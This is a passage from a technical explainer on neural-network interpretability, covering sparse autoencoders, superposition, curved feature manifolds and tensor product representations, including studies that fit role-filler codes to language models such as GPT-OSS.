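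Four of the five atoms for "tie" were near words for clothing, sports leagues, drawn matches and electrical wiring. The fifth, near "soprano" and "baritone", was a mistake. Such mistakes were common in the last one or two atoms, and allowing more than five atoms mostly added noise.

In a larger test, the method had to pick a word's true senses from a list of 20. When it chose four from each list, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses. Non-native English speakers did roughly as well.

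Repeated runs supported the figure of 2,000 atoms. When Arora and colleagues ran the procedure from different random starting points, many of the atoms in one run had a close match in another. Merging the duplicates from several runs left about 2,000 atoms. They excluded about 100 atoms that seemed to have no meaning.

This is an overcomplete dictionary of sparse features learned from word embeddings, six years before the toy models. However, a word has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so the embedding of "tie" sums all its senses, including those irrelevant to the sentence. In superposition, the active features depend on the particular input, so researchers had to apply sparse coding to a network's internal activations to find them.

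### Sparse autoencoders

The inner loop is slow, because it has to run again for every vector, and a language model produces an activation vector for every token it reads. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the loop with a single step:

x = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dx + c.

The first line is the encoder, which estimates the feature strengths from the activations. The second is the decoder, which reconstructs the activations from the strengths. Training adjusts both to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, as in sparse coding with S = |x|. An SAE reverses the order of the toy model, expanding a short vector into a long sparse list and then compressing it back into a short vector.

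*Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper from Anthropic, applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer. Its MLP had 512 neurons, and the dictionary the researchers studied most closely had 4,096 features. Some features responded to recognisable kinds of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested whether the method would work on a large model by training three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features were "dead", meaning they were not active on any of ten million tokens.

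| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

Anthropic did not publish the model's width, so the number of features per dimension is unknown. But even the smallest dictionary has 256 times as many features as models like Mistral 7B have dimensions (4,096).

Many of the remaining features were easy to interpret. One responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, even though the researchers had trained the SAE only on activations from text. Other features represented brain science, sarcasm or errors in computer code, and many responded to the same concept in several languages. When the researchers increased a feature's strength, the model's output changed in a way that fitted their interpretation of the feature.

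Rarer concepts tended to get their own feature only in larger dictionaries. The toy networks similarly stored frequent features first. But the result may reflect the SAE rather than Claude, since an SAE of limited size also reduces its error most by learning frequent features.

### What a one-step encoder gives up

The directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) also show the weakness of a one-step encoder. If only one of the three features is active at a time, at any positive strength, the encoder should output zero for the second feature whenever the first or third is active. Its weighted sum for the second feature, including the bias, must therefore not be positive for any positive multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1). But (0.6, 0.8) is a mixture of those two vectors with positive weights, so the sum is never positive for its positive multiples either. The encoder then outputs zero for the second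 feature even when that feature is active.

The encoder could succeed if active features always had a strength of 1, because ReLU(2.5h₁ + 2.5h₂ − 2.5) gives 1 for the second feature and 0 for the other two. But the formula fails when strengths vary. If the first feature has strength 2, the output for the second is 2.5. The inner loop of sparse coding avoids this error because it compares the features with one another.

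In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) considered sparse inputs with two or more active features, compressed into fewer dimensions in a way that still allows exact recovery. They proved that no encoder with one linear step and one nonlinear step can recover all such inputs, because the linear step produces only weighted sums of the m numbers in the compressed vector and the nonlinear step treats each sum separately. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return the best sparse code for every activation vector.

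O'Neill and colleagues then compared different encoders on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the strengths, iterative sparse coding recovered the true strengths best, with a correlation over 10% higher than the SAE's.

The results for a language model were less clear. O'Neill and colleagues trained three kinds of encoder on 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2, each with 16,896 features. To measure interpretability, they asked GPT-4o to describe a feature from examples that activated it. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the description to predict which new examples would activate the feature. A score of 1 means all the predictions were right.

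| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Active features | Median interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (SAE) | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Iterative, 100 steps | 0.070 | 19 | about 0.6 |

The iterative method's features were no more interpretable than the SAE's, despite its advantage on artificial data. O'Neill and colleagues think they had not trained it well enough. The encoder with a hidden layer produced clearly the most interpretable features, so interpretable features do not require a simple encoder.

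Simple encoders may be preferable, however, because a powerful one might find features that are present in the activations but that the language model never uses. The model's next layer starts with weighted sums, so it may be unable to use a feature that takes many steps to extract. O'Neill and colleagues reply that many layers of computation produced the activations, so restricting the encoder to a single step is too strict. The disagreement reflects different research goals. Iterative methods suit finding which features the vector contains, while simple encoders come closer to finding which features the next layer can read.

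SAEs also tend to underestimate feature strengths, for the same reason that the strength in the earlier example settled at 0.9 instead of 1. Klindt and colleagues describe newer versions that address this. They suggest that imperfect encoders may explain why SAEs do not always find the same features in different models, even though sparse coding should have only one solution under suitable conditions.

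### Sparse autoencoders as evidence for superposition

SAEs produce many sparse, meaningful directions, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. How strongly this supports the hypothesis depends on whether SAEs would produce similar directions even if it were false.

The number of features is weak evidence for superposition, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training. An SAE with a million columns will normally use more directions than the model has dimensions, whatever the activations are like. *Scaling Monosemanticity* introduces the linear representation and superposition hypotheses as assumptions, and describes dictionary learning as the natural method for anyone who accepts them. It does not present the number of features as a test. Arora and colleagues found overlap between repeated runs, which is better evidence because the data had some influence on the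 number of atoms.

Sparse strengths are not strong evidence either, since the penalty encourages them. Olshausen and Field measured this effect by running the inner loop with random components. The kurtosis of the strengths, which is high when most values are close to zero and a few are large, was 7 for the random components and 20 for the learned ones. Only the difference can reflect structure learned from the photographs.

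A more serious objection is that dictionary learning may find interpretable features even in a network that has not learned any. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied SAEs to transformers with random weights. The resulting features were rated about as interpretable by automated scoring as those from trained transformers. Interpretability alone therefore isn't enough to show that a network learned a feature during training.

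The usual reply is that the text itself has sparse structure. Even a random transformer gives each token a different vector, so its activations still depend on which words occur, and an SAE can recover a feature for a particular word from them. This explanation works much less well for a feature that responds to a bridge in several languages and in pictures. The reply therefore supports treating the more abstract features as learned, but researchers need a comparison with a random network before they treat a simple feature that way. Olshausen and Field's comparison with noise served a similar purpose for principal component analysis.

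Finding interpretable features also doesn't show that an activation vector is a sum of them. O'Neill and colleagues mention research on image models in which simple clustering scored higher than SAEs for interpretability. Clustering assigns each input to exactly one group, so it doesn't describe an activation vector as a sum of several features.

Experiments that change the strength of a feature avoid some of these problems, because they show that the feature's direction affects the model's output. A transformer with random weights would have no meaningful behaviour to change. But a direction can affect the output even if the model has no more features than dimensions. These experiments are therefore good evidence that some features are directions that affect the model's output, but only indirect evidence that the model represents more features than it has dimensions.

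Liu and colleagues tested a prediction more specific to superposition. Suppose two networks store the same n features in m dimensions, but use unrelated sets of directions. Standard measures of similarity between their activations depend on the directions as well as the features. For random directions, the expected similarity is about m/n when m is much smaller than n, so two networks with the same 10,000 features in 500 dimensions would score about 0.05. If SAEs recover the features, comparing those instead of the activations should raise the score.

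Liu and colleagues first confirmed this in simulations. They then found that SAE features were also more similar between trained image and language models than the raw activations were. They call this "consistent with superposition in real systems", which seems right. The features could have turned out to be no more similar than the activations, so the test is more informative than a list of interpretable features. But the features could also be similar because both SAEs respond to obvious properties of the same data, as the results on random transformers suggest.

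### Features that form curves

An SAE describes activations with separate directions, but some features, such as the circle of weekdays, vary continuously. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar curved shapes for age, temperature and colour in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They call these shapes manifolds, a mathematical term for curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional equivalents. When they moved the activations gradually from the typical position for "Wednesday" to the one for "Thursday", the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the shape affects what the model does.

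In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) studied how Llama 2 7B represents the release dates of songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. The dates lay along a curve that passed through several dimensions. Shifting the activations along this curve changed the years the model gave for well-known works.

Bending such a line can help a network pick out a single decade. If the dates lay on a straight line, every weighted sum would rise or fall steadily with the date, so a threshold could pick out "after 1970" but not "the 1970s". On a curved line, a weighted sum can be high for one decade and low before and after it. Modell found that simple linear readouts could roughly separate the decades, and that the same method could separate many US states on a surface representing places.

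Curved features conflict with the strong claim that every feature is a single direction, but not necessarily with superposition. Bhalla and colleagues replace the sum of directions with a sum of points, one from each active manifold, and assume that only a few manifolds are active at once. If every manifold is a straight line from the origin, this reduces to the ordinary equation h = Σ xᵢdᵢ. In general, manifold i needs kᵢ dimensions to contain it, and there is superposition when the kᵢ add up to more than the number of dimensions in the layer.

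Modell also considers manifolds compatible with superposition, but uses the word in its older sense, to mean summation. The experiments on dates and places therefore support the claim that curved features add together, but do not test whether a model packs them into fewer dimensions than they would need separately.

An SAE can describe a manifold with a small group of directions that together span the whole shape. A circle lies in a plane, so two directions are enough, or three if the strengths cannot be negative. Alternatively, each direction can cover a small part of the shape, with one feature for Monday, another for Tuesday and so on. Bhalla and colleagues call this second arrangement tiling and compare it to populations of brain neurons in which each neuron responds to a limited range of values. It is also close to a coarse code, in which overlapping zones together specify a position.

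To find out which arrangement SAEs learn, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial data by adding up points from known manifolds in 128 dimensions, and trained SAEs with 512 features. Small groups of features described whole manifolds best when about four features were allowed to be active at once. With fewer, the manifolds broke up among unrelated features, and with many more, several redundant features responded to each point. In language models, the SAEs produced a mixture of the two arrangements, which explains why the curves are hard to see when researchers examine features one at a time.

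Bhalla and colleagues use this to reinterpret some disappointing results with SAEs. Repeated training runs may find different features because there are many equally good ways to tile a curve. Changing one feature may have little effect, or an erratic one, because it pushes the activations off the curve instead of along it. A feature may also be hard to interpret because it makes sense only as part of a group. Klindt and colleagues had blamed the differences between training runs on weak encoders. If they are right, a better encoder should make the features more consistent, which it should not do if the cause is the many ways to tile a curve.

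Continuous variation had already appeared in the work on word senses. Arora and colleagues noted that nearby directions seemed to represent the same topic, and advised readers to think of a topic as a small region rather than a point. They still described each region with a single atom, but an SAE with a much larger dictionary could divide such a region among many features.

Tiling also makes the size of a dictionary an unreliable guide to how much a model has packed into a layer. Seven features for the days of the week may describe one circle that needs only two dimensions. On this view, researchers would have to group the features into manifolds and add up the dimensions of each manifold before comparing the total with the width of the layer. Bhalla and colleagues took a first step by grouping features by whether they tend to be active together or exclude one another. On their artificial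 data, this recovered the original manifolds. They warn that the method is less reliable for real models, in which one feature may respond to parts of several manifolds.

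## Tensor products that bind fillers to roles

Suppose an SAE recovered every feature of an activation vector without error, and the active features were "cats", "chase" and "dogs". The list would fit both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", because it leaves out which animal does the chasing. Tensor product representations (TPRs) store that information in the vector itself.

### The binding problem

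As with the red triangle and the blue square, adding the vectors for the parts does not capture how they are combined, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum. The binding problem is how to represent which item goes with which position or property, as well as which items are present. It arises wherever order or arrangement matters. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) contrasts a duck perched on a capybara with a capybara perched on a duck.

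Interference is a different problem because it usually shrinks as a layer gets wider, whereas the sums for the two sentences are equal at any width, even if the word vectors are orthogonal.

One solution is to give each position its own group of units. Smolensky describes NETtalk, a 1980s program that learned to pronounce written English. Its input was a letter with three neighbours on each side, with a separate group of units for each of the seven positions. This keeps the letters apart, but the designer has to fix the number of positions in advance, and what the network learns about a letter in one position does not automatically carry over to the others. A transformer does something similar by keeping a separate vector for each token, but the binding problem returns when one vector has to hold information about several tokens.

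Another solution is an atomic pair feature, a single direction for a combination such as "cats-as-agent", which means that the cats do the chasing. A plain sum of these features can represent the sentence, but the network needs a separate direction for every word in every role.

### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky instead computes the vector for each combination from a vector for the filler and a vector for the role. The first step is to choose a set of roles and describe the structure as a list of fillers in roles. The string "aba", for example, has "a" in the first position, "b" in the second and "a" in the third. The second step is to bind each filler vector f to its role vector r by taking their tensor product, f ⊗ r. For two vectors, this is a matrix that contains every number in f multiplied by every number in r. The last step is to add up the matrices:

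T = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ.

Let cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1). The example omits the verb because it is the same in both sentences. The matrix for cats ⊗ agent has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the matrix for dogs ⊗ patient has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum, which represents "cats chase dogs", has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The matrix for "dogs chase cats" has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the two sentences now have different representations.

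The role vectors do not have to be orthogonal. The table lists the two rows of each matrix for two choices of the patient vector.

| Patient vector | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, 1) and (1, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) |

In a network, each entry of the matrix is the activation of a "binding unit", which multiplies the activation of one filler unit by that of one role unit. If filler units stand for properties such as "animal" and role units for properties such as "early in the sentence", each binding unit represents a conjunction of two properties. A network with σ filler units and ρ role units has σρ binding units, all of which can help represent every word of the sentence.

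### Getting the filler back

To find out which filler occupies a role, a network multiplies T by a suitable vector u, which means taking the dot product of each row with u. The result is

Tu = Σ fᵢ (rᵢ · u),

a sum of all the fillers, each weighted by the dot product of its role with u. If the role vectors are orthogonal and have length 1, the role's own vector works as u. With patient = (0, 1), multiplying the matrix for "cats chase dogs" by the agent vector gives (1, 0), which is "cats".

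With patient = (0.6, 0.8), the same calculation gives (1, 0.6), or cats + 0.6 dogs. The "dogs" term appears because the two role vectors have a dot product of 0.6. The readout vector (1, −0.75), which separated two features with these same directions, removes it. Multiplying the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) by this vector gives 1 and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, which is exactly "cats". The corresponding vector for the patient, (0, 1.25), gives exactly "dogs".

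Mathematicians call these readout vectors the dual vectors of the roles. Smolensky proved that they exist whenever the vectors of the occupied roles are linearly independent, and that unbinding is then exact if each role has one filler. For a complete set of independent roles, the dual vectors are the rows of the inverse of the matrix whose columns are the role vectors (Fernandez, Çelikyılmaz and colleagues, 2018, *Learning and Analyzing Vector Encoding of Symbolic Representations*).

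The theorem places no condition on the fillers. They can overlap as much as the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas do, and there can be many more of them than filler units. Unbinding still returns the correct filler vector, though the network may then have to identify which of many similar words that vector represents.

If there are more roles than role units, the role vectors cannot all be linearly independent. A structure that fills too many of them has no complete set of dual vectors. Smolensky then uses each role's own vector for the readout and accepts some error. When the network reads role i, the filler of role j intrudes with the relative weight

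(rⱼ · rᵢ) / ‖rᵢ‖².

This is the same kind of interference as in a sum of overlapping feature directions, but between roles. Smolensky calculated its expected size for random role vectors of length 1. With 100 role units, one role intrudes on another by about 0.08 on average, ignoring sign. After about 13 bindings, the intrusions add up to as much as the correct filler. Smolensky notes that this estimate is very conservative, because real intrusions have both signs and partly cancel. The √(k/m) estimate for random directions gives interference of only about 0.35 from a dozen other bindings.

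With tensor products, a fixed number of units can represent strings of any length, though errors grow gradually as the strings get longer. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation. A system like NETtalk, by contrast, stores seven letters perfectly but cannot store an eighth.

Fillers and roles enter the tensor product in the same way, so a network can also use a filler to retrieve its role. If "cats" occurs several times, the result is the sum of the vectors for all the roles it occupies. A single linear step can therefore show everywhere a word occurs in a sentence.

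### The choice of roles

Binding removes only the ambiguities that the roles distinguish. Suppose we store "cats chase dogs" and "birds chase worms" in one representation by adding their matrices. If both sentences use the same agent and patient roles, the total is the same as for "cats chase worms" and "birds chase dogs". The binding problem therefore recurs at the level of sentences, because the total doesn't preserve which agent and patient belong to the same sentence.

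Smolensky discusses the same difficulty with pairs of letters and avoids it by choosing different roles. The role could be "just before b" instead of "first position", so that the pair "ab" becomes the letter "a" in that role. Adding "ab" and "cd" then gives a different result from adding "ad" and "cb". But with such roles, different strings can get the same representation when the same letters recur in the same context. Another solution is to bind each whole sentence to a label. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2020), in *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations*, call the resulting sum of labelled objects a protected sum.

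A related limit concerns what later layers can read. With first and second position as roles, the four strings "ax", "bx", "ay" and "by" always satisfy

T(ax) + T(by) = T(ay) + T(bx),

whatever the filler and role vectors are. No weighted sum of the binding units can therefore be high for "ax" and "by" but low for the other two. This is the difficulty with "wig", "leg", "weg" and "lig" in the tiny language of Hinton and colleagues, and binding letters to positions does not remove it. Smolensky expected that some tasks would require extra units for larger combinations, much like the units for "wi" and "le".

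### Structures inside structures

The filler of a role can itself be a structure. In "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", Mark is the agent of the eating, and the eating is the object of the causing. A TPR represents this by binding twice:

Mark ⊗ agent of eating ⊗ object of causing.

The result is a three-dimensional array of numbers, with one entry for every combination of a filler unit and two role units.

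Trees work the same way. In the tree [a [b c]], the symbol "b" is the left child of the right child, so its role combines "left" and "right". Smolensky showed that basic operations on such trees are linear if the role vectors are linearly independent. To extract the subtree [b c], for example, a matrix changes the role "left child of the right child" to "left child", makes the matching change for "c", and deletes "a". The matrix acts only on the roles, so it works for any symbols, and the network does not have to decode the tree into symbols and build a new one.

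Each level of binding multiplies the number of units required by the number of role units. With 128 filler units and 32 role units, one level needs 4,096 units, two levels need 131,072, and three need about 4.2 million. Smolensky listed this "potentially prohibitive growth" among the problems still to solve, and suggested studying what happens when a network discards some of its binding units.

By Smolensky's analysis, an existing program already did this. DCPS, with its 2,000 units for triples of symbols, is equivalent to a tensor product of three groups of 2,000 units, one group for each position in the triple. The full product would have eight billion binding units. DCPS keeps only those that combine the first units of all three groups, the second units, and so on. (Its units are on or off, so the equivalence needs an addition rule in which 1 + 1 = 1.)

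### Circular convolution

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, kept the size constant by adding binding units together instead of discarding them. The method requires filler and role vectors of the same length n, so that their tensor product is a square matrix. It adds up the entries along each diagonal, continuing at the opposite edge when a diagonal leaves the matrix. For a role vector c and a filler vector x with three numbers each, the result is

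t₀ = c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂

t₁ = c₁x₀ + c₀x₁ + c₂x₂

t₂ = c₂x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₀x₂.

This operation, called circular convolution, reduces the nine products to three numbers. Because the result has the same length as the original vectors, it can serve as a filler in another structure. The vector for "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" is therefore no longer than the vector for "Mark".

The compression loses information, as the two-dimensional example shows. Convolving cats = (1, 0) with agent = (1, 0) gives (1, 0), and so does convolving dogs = (0, 1) with patient = (0, 1), so "cats-as-agent" and "dogs-as-patient" are the same vector. Plate used long vectors of random numbers to make such collisions unlikely.

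A related operation, circular correlation, then approximately reverses the binding. Correlating the stored vector with the role vector gives the filler plus noise. Plate's formulas imply that, even for a single pair, the noise is about as long as the filler vector, but it points in no particular direction. In 1,000 dimensions, the dot product of the result with the correct filler is about 1, and with any other random vector it is typically a few hundredths, so a clean-up memory can identify the correct filler.

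Plate estimated that a vector of 512 numbers can comfortably store three pairs of items from a vocabulary of 1,024. Identifying those items takes about 60 bits, which is little information for 512 numbers to hold. Plate accepted this inefficiency to keep the vector's length fixed, and recommended the method for small, cohesive structures rather than long lists.

Circular convolution also gives the same result regardless of the order of its inputs, so the agent of an object and the object of an agent can have the same representation. Using different role vectors for each verb, such as "agent of eating" and "agent of causing", removes most of these ambiguities. Some can remain when a structure contains others of the same kind.

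Other vector symbolic architectures compress the tensor product differently. Gayler's, for example, multiplies two vectors element by element, which keeps only the main diagonal of the tensor product matrix. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* reports that later work by Hiratani and Sompolinsky describes both the full tensor product and circular convolution as cases of a general "quadratic binding". According to beim Graben and colleagues, the compressed versions need a clean-up step, whereas tensor products of basis vectors preserve the structure faithfully.

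### A dictionary whose directions factor

These compressed codes all apply a linear map to a tensor product. For circular convolution in three dimensions, the map is a matrix of zeros and ones with three rows and nine columns, and each row adds up three of the nine products. McCoy and colleagues allow any matrix W and add a constant vector b:

h = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

They call this a linearly transformed TPR. Because W is linear, it can act on each binding separately:

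h = Σ W(fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

Apart from the constant, this is the equation h = Dx. The features are pairs of a filler and a role, each with a strength of 1 if the pair is present, and the direction for a pair is

d(f, r) = W(f ⊗ r).

Each column of the dictionary therefore depends only on one filler vector, one role vector and a matrix W that all the pairs share, whereas the columns for atomic pair features can be any vectors.

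Frady and colleagues had derived a similar result for Gayler's architecture. They started with one dictionary of random fillers and another of random roles, and used a sparse list to select from each, which produced two dense vectors. Multiplying these vectors element by element gives the same result as taking the tensor product of the two sparse lists and compressing it with a larger dictionary. Each column of that dictionary is the element-by-element product of one filler vector and one role vector. This equation links TPRs to compressed sensing, with the tensor product as the sparse signal and the bound vector as its compressed form.

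A tensor product can have far fewer entries than there are filler-role pairs. For example, 50,000 fillers, roughly the vocabulary of a language model, and 32 linearly independent roles form 50,000 × 32 = 1.6 million pairs. If each filler vector has 128 numbers and each role vector has 32, the tensor product has 128 × 32 = 4,096 entries, which W can map to a layer of the same width.

| | Atomic pair features | Factored directions |
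|---|---|---|
| Pair directions | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |
| Numbers for the fillers | – | 6.4 million |
| Numbers for the roles | – | 1,024 |
| Numbers for W | – | 16.8 million |
| Total | 6.6 billion | 23 million |
| Numbers to add for a new filler | 131,072 | 128 |

The atomic pair features require about 280 times as many numbers. Their total is close to the number of weights in Mistral 7B, which has the same width. McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to use such features, because a model would have to learn an independent direction for every combination of word and position.

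The difference also affects learning. With atomic pair features, experience with "zebras-as-agent" does not determine the direction for "zebras-as-patient". In the factored code, a network that has learned the vector for "zebras" in one role can already compute the other 31 directions. McCoy and colleagues use this difference to test which kind of code trained networks have.

The factored code is in superposition, since it has about 390 pair directions for every dimension. It also meets the sparsity condition, because if each role has one filler, at most 32 of the 1.6 million pairs are present at once. The code still has complete role structure, and if W is invertible, a network can undo W and unbind each role exactly. Superposition and TPRs are therefore compatible.

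However, factoring does not reduce interference. When all 32 roles are occupied, the typical interference is about 0.09 whether the pair directions are random or factored. In the random code, the 31 other pairs each contribute a little of it. In the factored code with orthogonal roles and no transformation, the other roles contribute nothing. All the interference comes from the role's own filler, because 50,000 filler vectors share 128 dimensions.

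Factoring also makes some combinations of pairs harder to distinguish. Frady and colleagues point out that if a weighted sum of filler vectors is zero, it stays zero after every filler is bound to the same role. Any 129 vectors in 128 dimensions have such a sum, so as few as 129 pair directions can cancel out. It would take 4,097 random directions to cancel out in 4,096 dimensions. This hardly matters if a role has only one filler, but it could cause errors if a role holds many at once.

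Whether a TPR counts as superposition also depends on what counts as a feature. Suppose the 128 dimensions of the filler space stand for 128 independent properties, such as "animal" or "plural", and each word is a combination of them. Pairing the properties with the 32 roles gives 4,096 features, one for every dimension of the layer. The vectors are the same, but described this way they involve no superposition. In Olah's terms, the network represents words by composition. The figure of 1.6 million counts word-role pairs, which might not be the network's basic features.

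### What each theory leaves open

The superposition hypothesis sets no rule for how feature directions relate to one another, except that interference must stay manageable. Both dictionaries in the table would satisfy the hypothesis. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that occurred together affected one another's directions, but no two features represented the same item in different roles.

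Wattenberg and Viégas show how this gap could mislead researchers. They consider a network that represents an ordered pair of vectors x and y as x + Ay, where A is a fixed random matrix. This is another way to write a factored code, with one matrix per role and a first matrix that leaves its filler unchanged. If x and y are sparse sums of the same features, a method such as an SAE will probably find two directions for each feature, v for the first position and Av for the second. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. An SAE would count them as separate features, although they represent the same concept and A maps v to Av in every pair. With 32 roles, a concept could have 32 such directions, so a long list of features might come from a much shorter list of concepts.

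Echo features could also affect attempts to control a network. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token to the current one, and researchers look for a direction that represents toxic text. Depending on which tokens they study, they might find v, Av or a mixture. A direction that predicts toxic output well might then be poor at preventing it, because the network could use the two copies differently. Wattenberg and Viégas present this as a plausible but speculative explanation for reports that the directions that best predict behaviour differ from those that best change it.

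TPRs do not explain which features a network will learn or why. The theory starts from fillers and roles that someone has already chosen, and the same string can have several sets of roles, such as positions counted from the left, positions counted from the right or neighbouring letters. Unlike the toy models, the theory also does not predict that a network will drop rare or unimportant fillers.

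Smolensky did consider learning. An earlier technical report described a small network that adjusts role vectors to minimise the total error in unbinding. This resembles the way the toy networks spread their directions apart to reduce interference, but the list of roles must already be known. Some researchers expected networks to find their own ways of representing sentences, and Smolensky replied that someone would still have to explain how the learned representations worked. McCoy and colleagues likewise separate the question of what features a network represents from how it represents them. They address only the second question, and supply the roles themselves.

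## Tests for role-filler structure in trained networks

A network could store "cats-as-agent" along a direction unrelated to any other, or it could build that direction from a vector for "cats" and a vector for "agent". Both arrangements fit the superposition hypothesis. In 2024, Wattenberg and Viégas warned about echo features and objected to treating a representation as a bag of directions, which lists the items present but leaves out how they relate. They called on researchers to look for role-filler schemes in language models.

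Three studies from 2026 test for role-filler structure by fitting tensor products to trained networks, and all three report good fits. However, a tensor product with enough adjustable parameters also fits a code made of unrelated directions. Most of the studies' results are therefore consistent with either arrangement, and the few that are consistent with only one deserve the most weight.

### Fitting a tensor product to a network

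McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER ("dissecting compositionality in vector representations"). A researcher chooses a set of roles and describes every input as a list of filler-role pairs. DISCOVER then fits a linearly transformed TPR, adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the constant b to match the network's own vector for each input as closely as possible. The researcher then replaces the network's vector with the fitted one. If the rest of the network still gives the right answer, the formula has captured what the answer depends on.

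McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky introduced the method in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2019). They applied it to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, and to models that turn a sentence into a single vector.

The simplest of the 2026 experiments used small networks that read a list of up to six letters and copied it, reversed it or interleaved letters from its two ends. McCoy and colleagues tried five sets of roles.

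| Role scheme | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | second | 6 |
| Right to left | third from the end | 6 |
| Bidirectional | second and third from the end | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | 1 |

They trained four types of network on each of the three tasks. With bidirectional roles, the substitutes gave the right output more than 99% of the time in eleven of the twelve combinations, and 97.3% of the time in the other. Neighbour roles did worse, although they gave DISCOVER far more numbers to adjust. For a recurrent network that reversed lists, right-to-left roles worked nearly as well as bidirectional ones and left-to-right roles worked badly, as one would expect from the task. A bag of words failed on all three tasks and worked fairly well only for networks that sorted letters into alphabetical order, where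 the original order makes no difference.

A good fit does not identify the network's roles exactly. Bidirectional roles contain all the information in left-to-right roles, so they also fit a network that uses only left-to-right positions.

A fit can fail, because the formula is restrictive. With left-to-right roles, for example, the vectors for "ax" and "by" must have the same sum as those for "ay" and "bx". But any code that adds up one vector for each letter in each position meets this condition, even if those vectors are not products of a letter vector and a position vector. A successful fit is therefore good evidence that the network adds vectors and uses the chosen positions, but not that it binds letters to positions by multiplication.

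### A sentence in the vector for a full stop

A language model has a separate vector for every token, so researchers must decide which vector might represent a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues chose the vector for the full stop, the first token that a left-to-right model processes after all the words. They studied seven models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma 3 27B.

They first checked that these vectors contain the sentence by training a separate transformer to write out the text from the full stop's vector alone. It made no errors on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It usually reproduced, word for word, more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns and more than half of a set of longer sentences with varied grammar.

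On the lists, DISCOVER's substitutes worked about as well as the real vectors, and on the simple sentences they worked perfectly. For the longer sentences, roles based on word position did much better than roles based on grammar, even when the separate transformer had to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence itself. The vector for the full stop apparently records mainly word order.

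For the longer sentences, replacing the model's vectors with the substitutes improved accuracy, from 71% to 96% in the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors only approximately have the structure of a TPR, and that DISCOVER produces a clean version of that structure. They take this as support for Smolensky's view that neural networks are almost, but not quite, symbol systems.

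The improvement may arise because DISCOVER builds its substitute from the sentence rather than from the model's vector, so it can restore words that the vector has blurred or lost. The result still shows that the separate transformer relies on a regular contribution from each word in each position. It doesn't show what the rest of the vector is for, and McCoy and colleagues think the deviations might be useful rather than noise.

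### Substitutions and edits inside GPT-OSS

A separate transformer can show that information is present, but not that the language model uses it. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced vectors inside GPT-OSS during six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three grammatical changes (active to passive, past to present, statement to question). They replaced the vectors in all 25 layers for every input token that varied between examples.

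In the best role scheme, each token's vector held that token and all earlier ones. Each role specified a token's position and the position of the vector holding it, such as "the subject noun, within the vector for the object's adjective". When vectors built with this scheme replaced its own, GPT-OSS solved almost as many problems. The largest gap, in arithmetic, was 2.36 percentage points. Schemes in which each vector held only its own token did worse, so each of the model's vectors seems to carry several role-filler pairs.

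If the vectors are sums of pairs, researchers should be able to replace one pair with another. To change the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, the researchers subtracted the predicted vector for 3 in its role and added the one for 8 in the same role. They did this in every vector that should contain the number. If the edit works, GPT-OSS answers −34 instead of −14. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time, and the average across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

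Some edits changed a word's role instead of the word itself. Moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject worked in 98.0% of trials on the present-tense task, and moving a whole prepositional phrase worked in 89.2%. Editing only the word's own vector was almost as effective as editing the later vectors too when the edit changed the word, but much less effective when it changed the word's role. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly in the word's own vector, but to spread its position in the structure over several tokens.

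One test asked whether such edits change only the order of words. Consider these two sentences:

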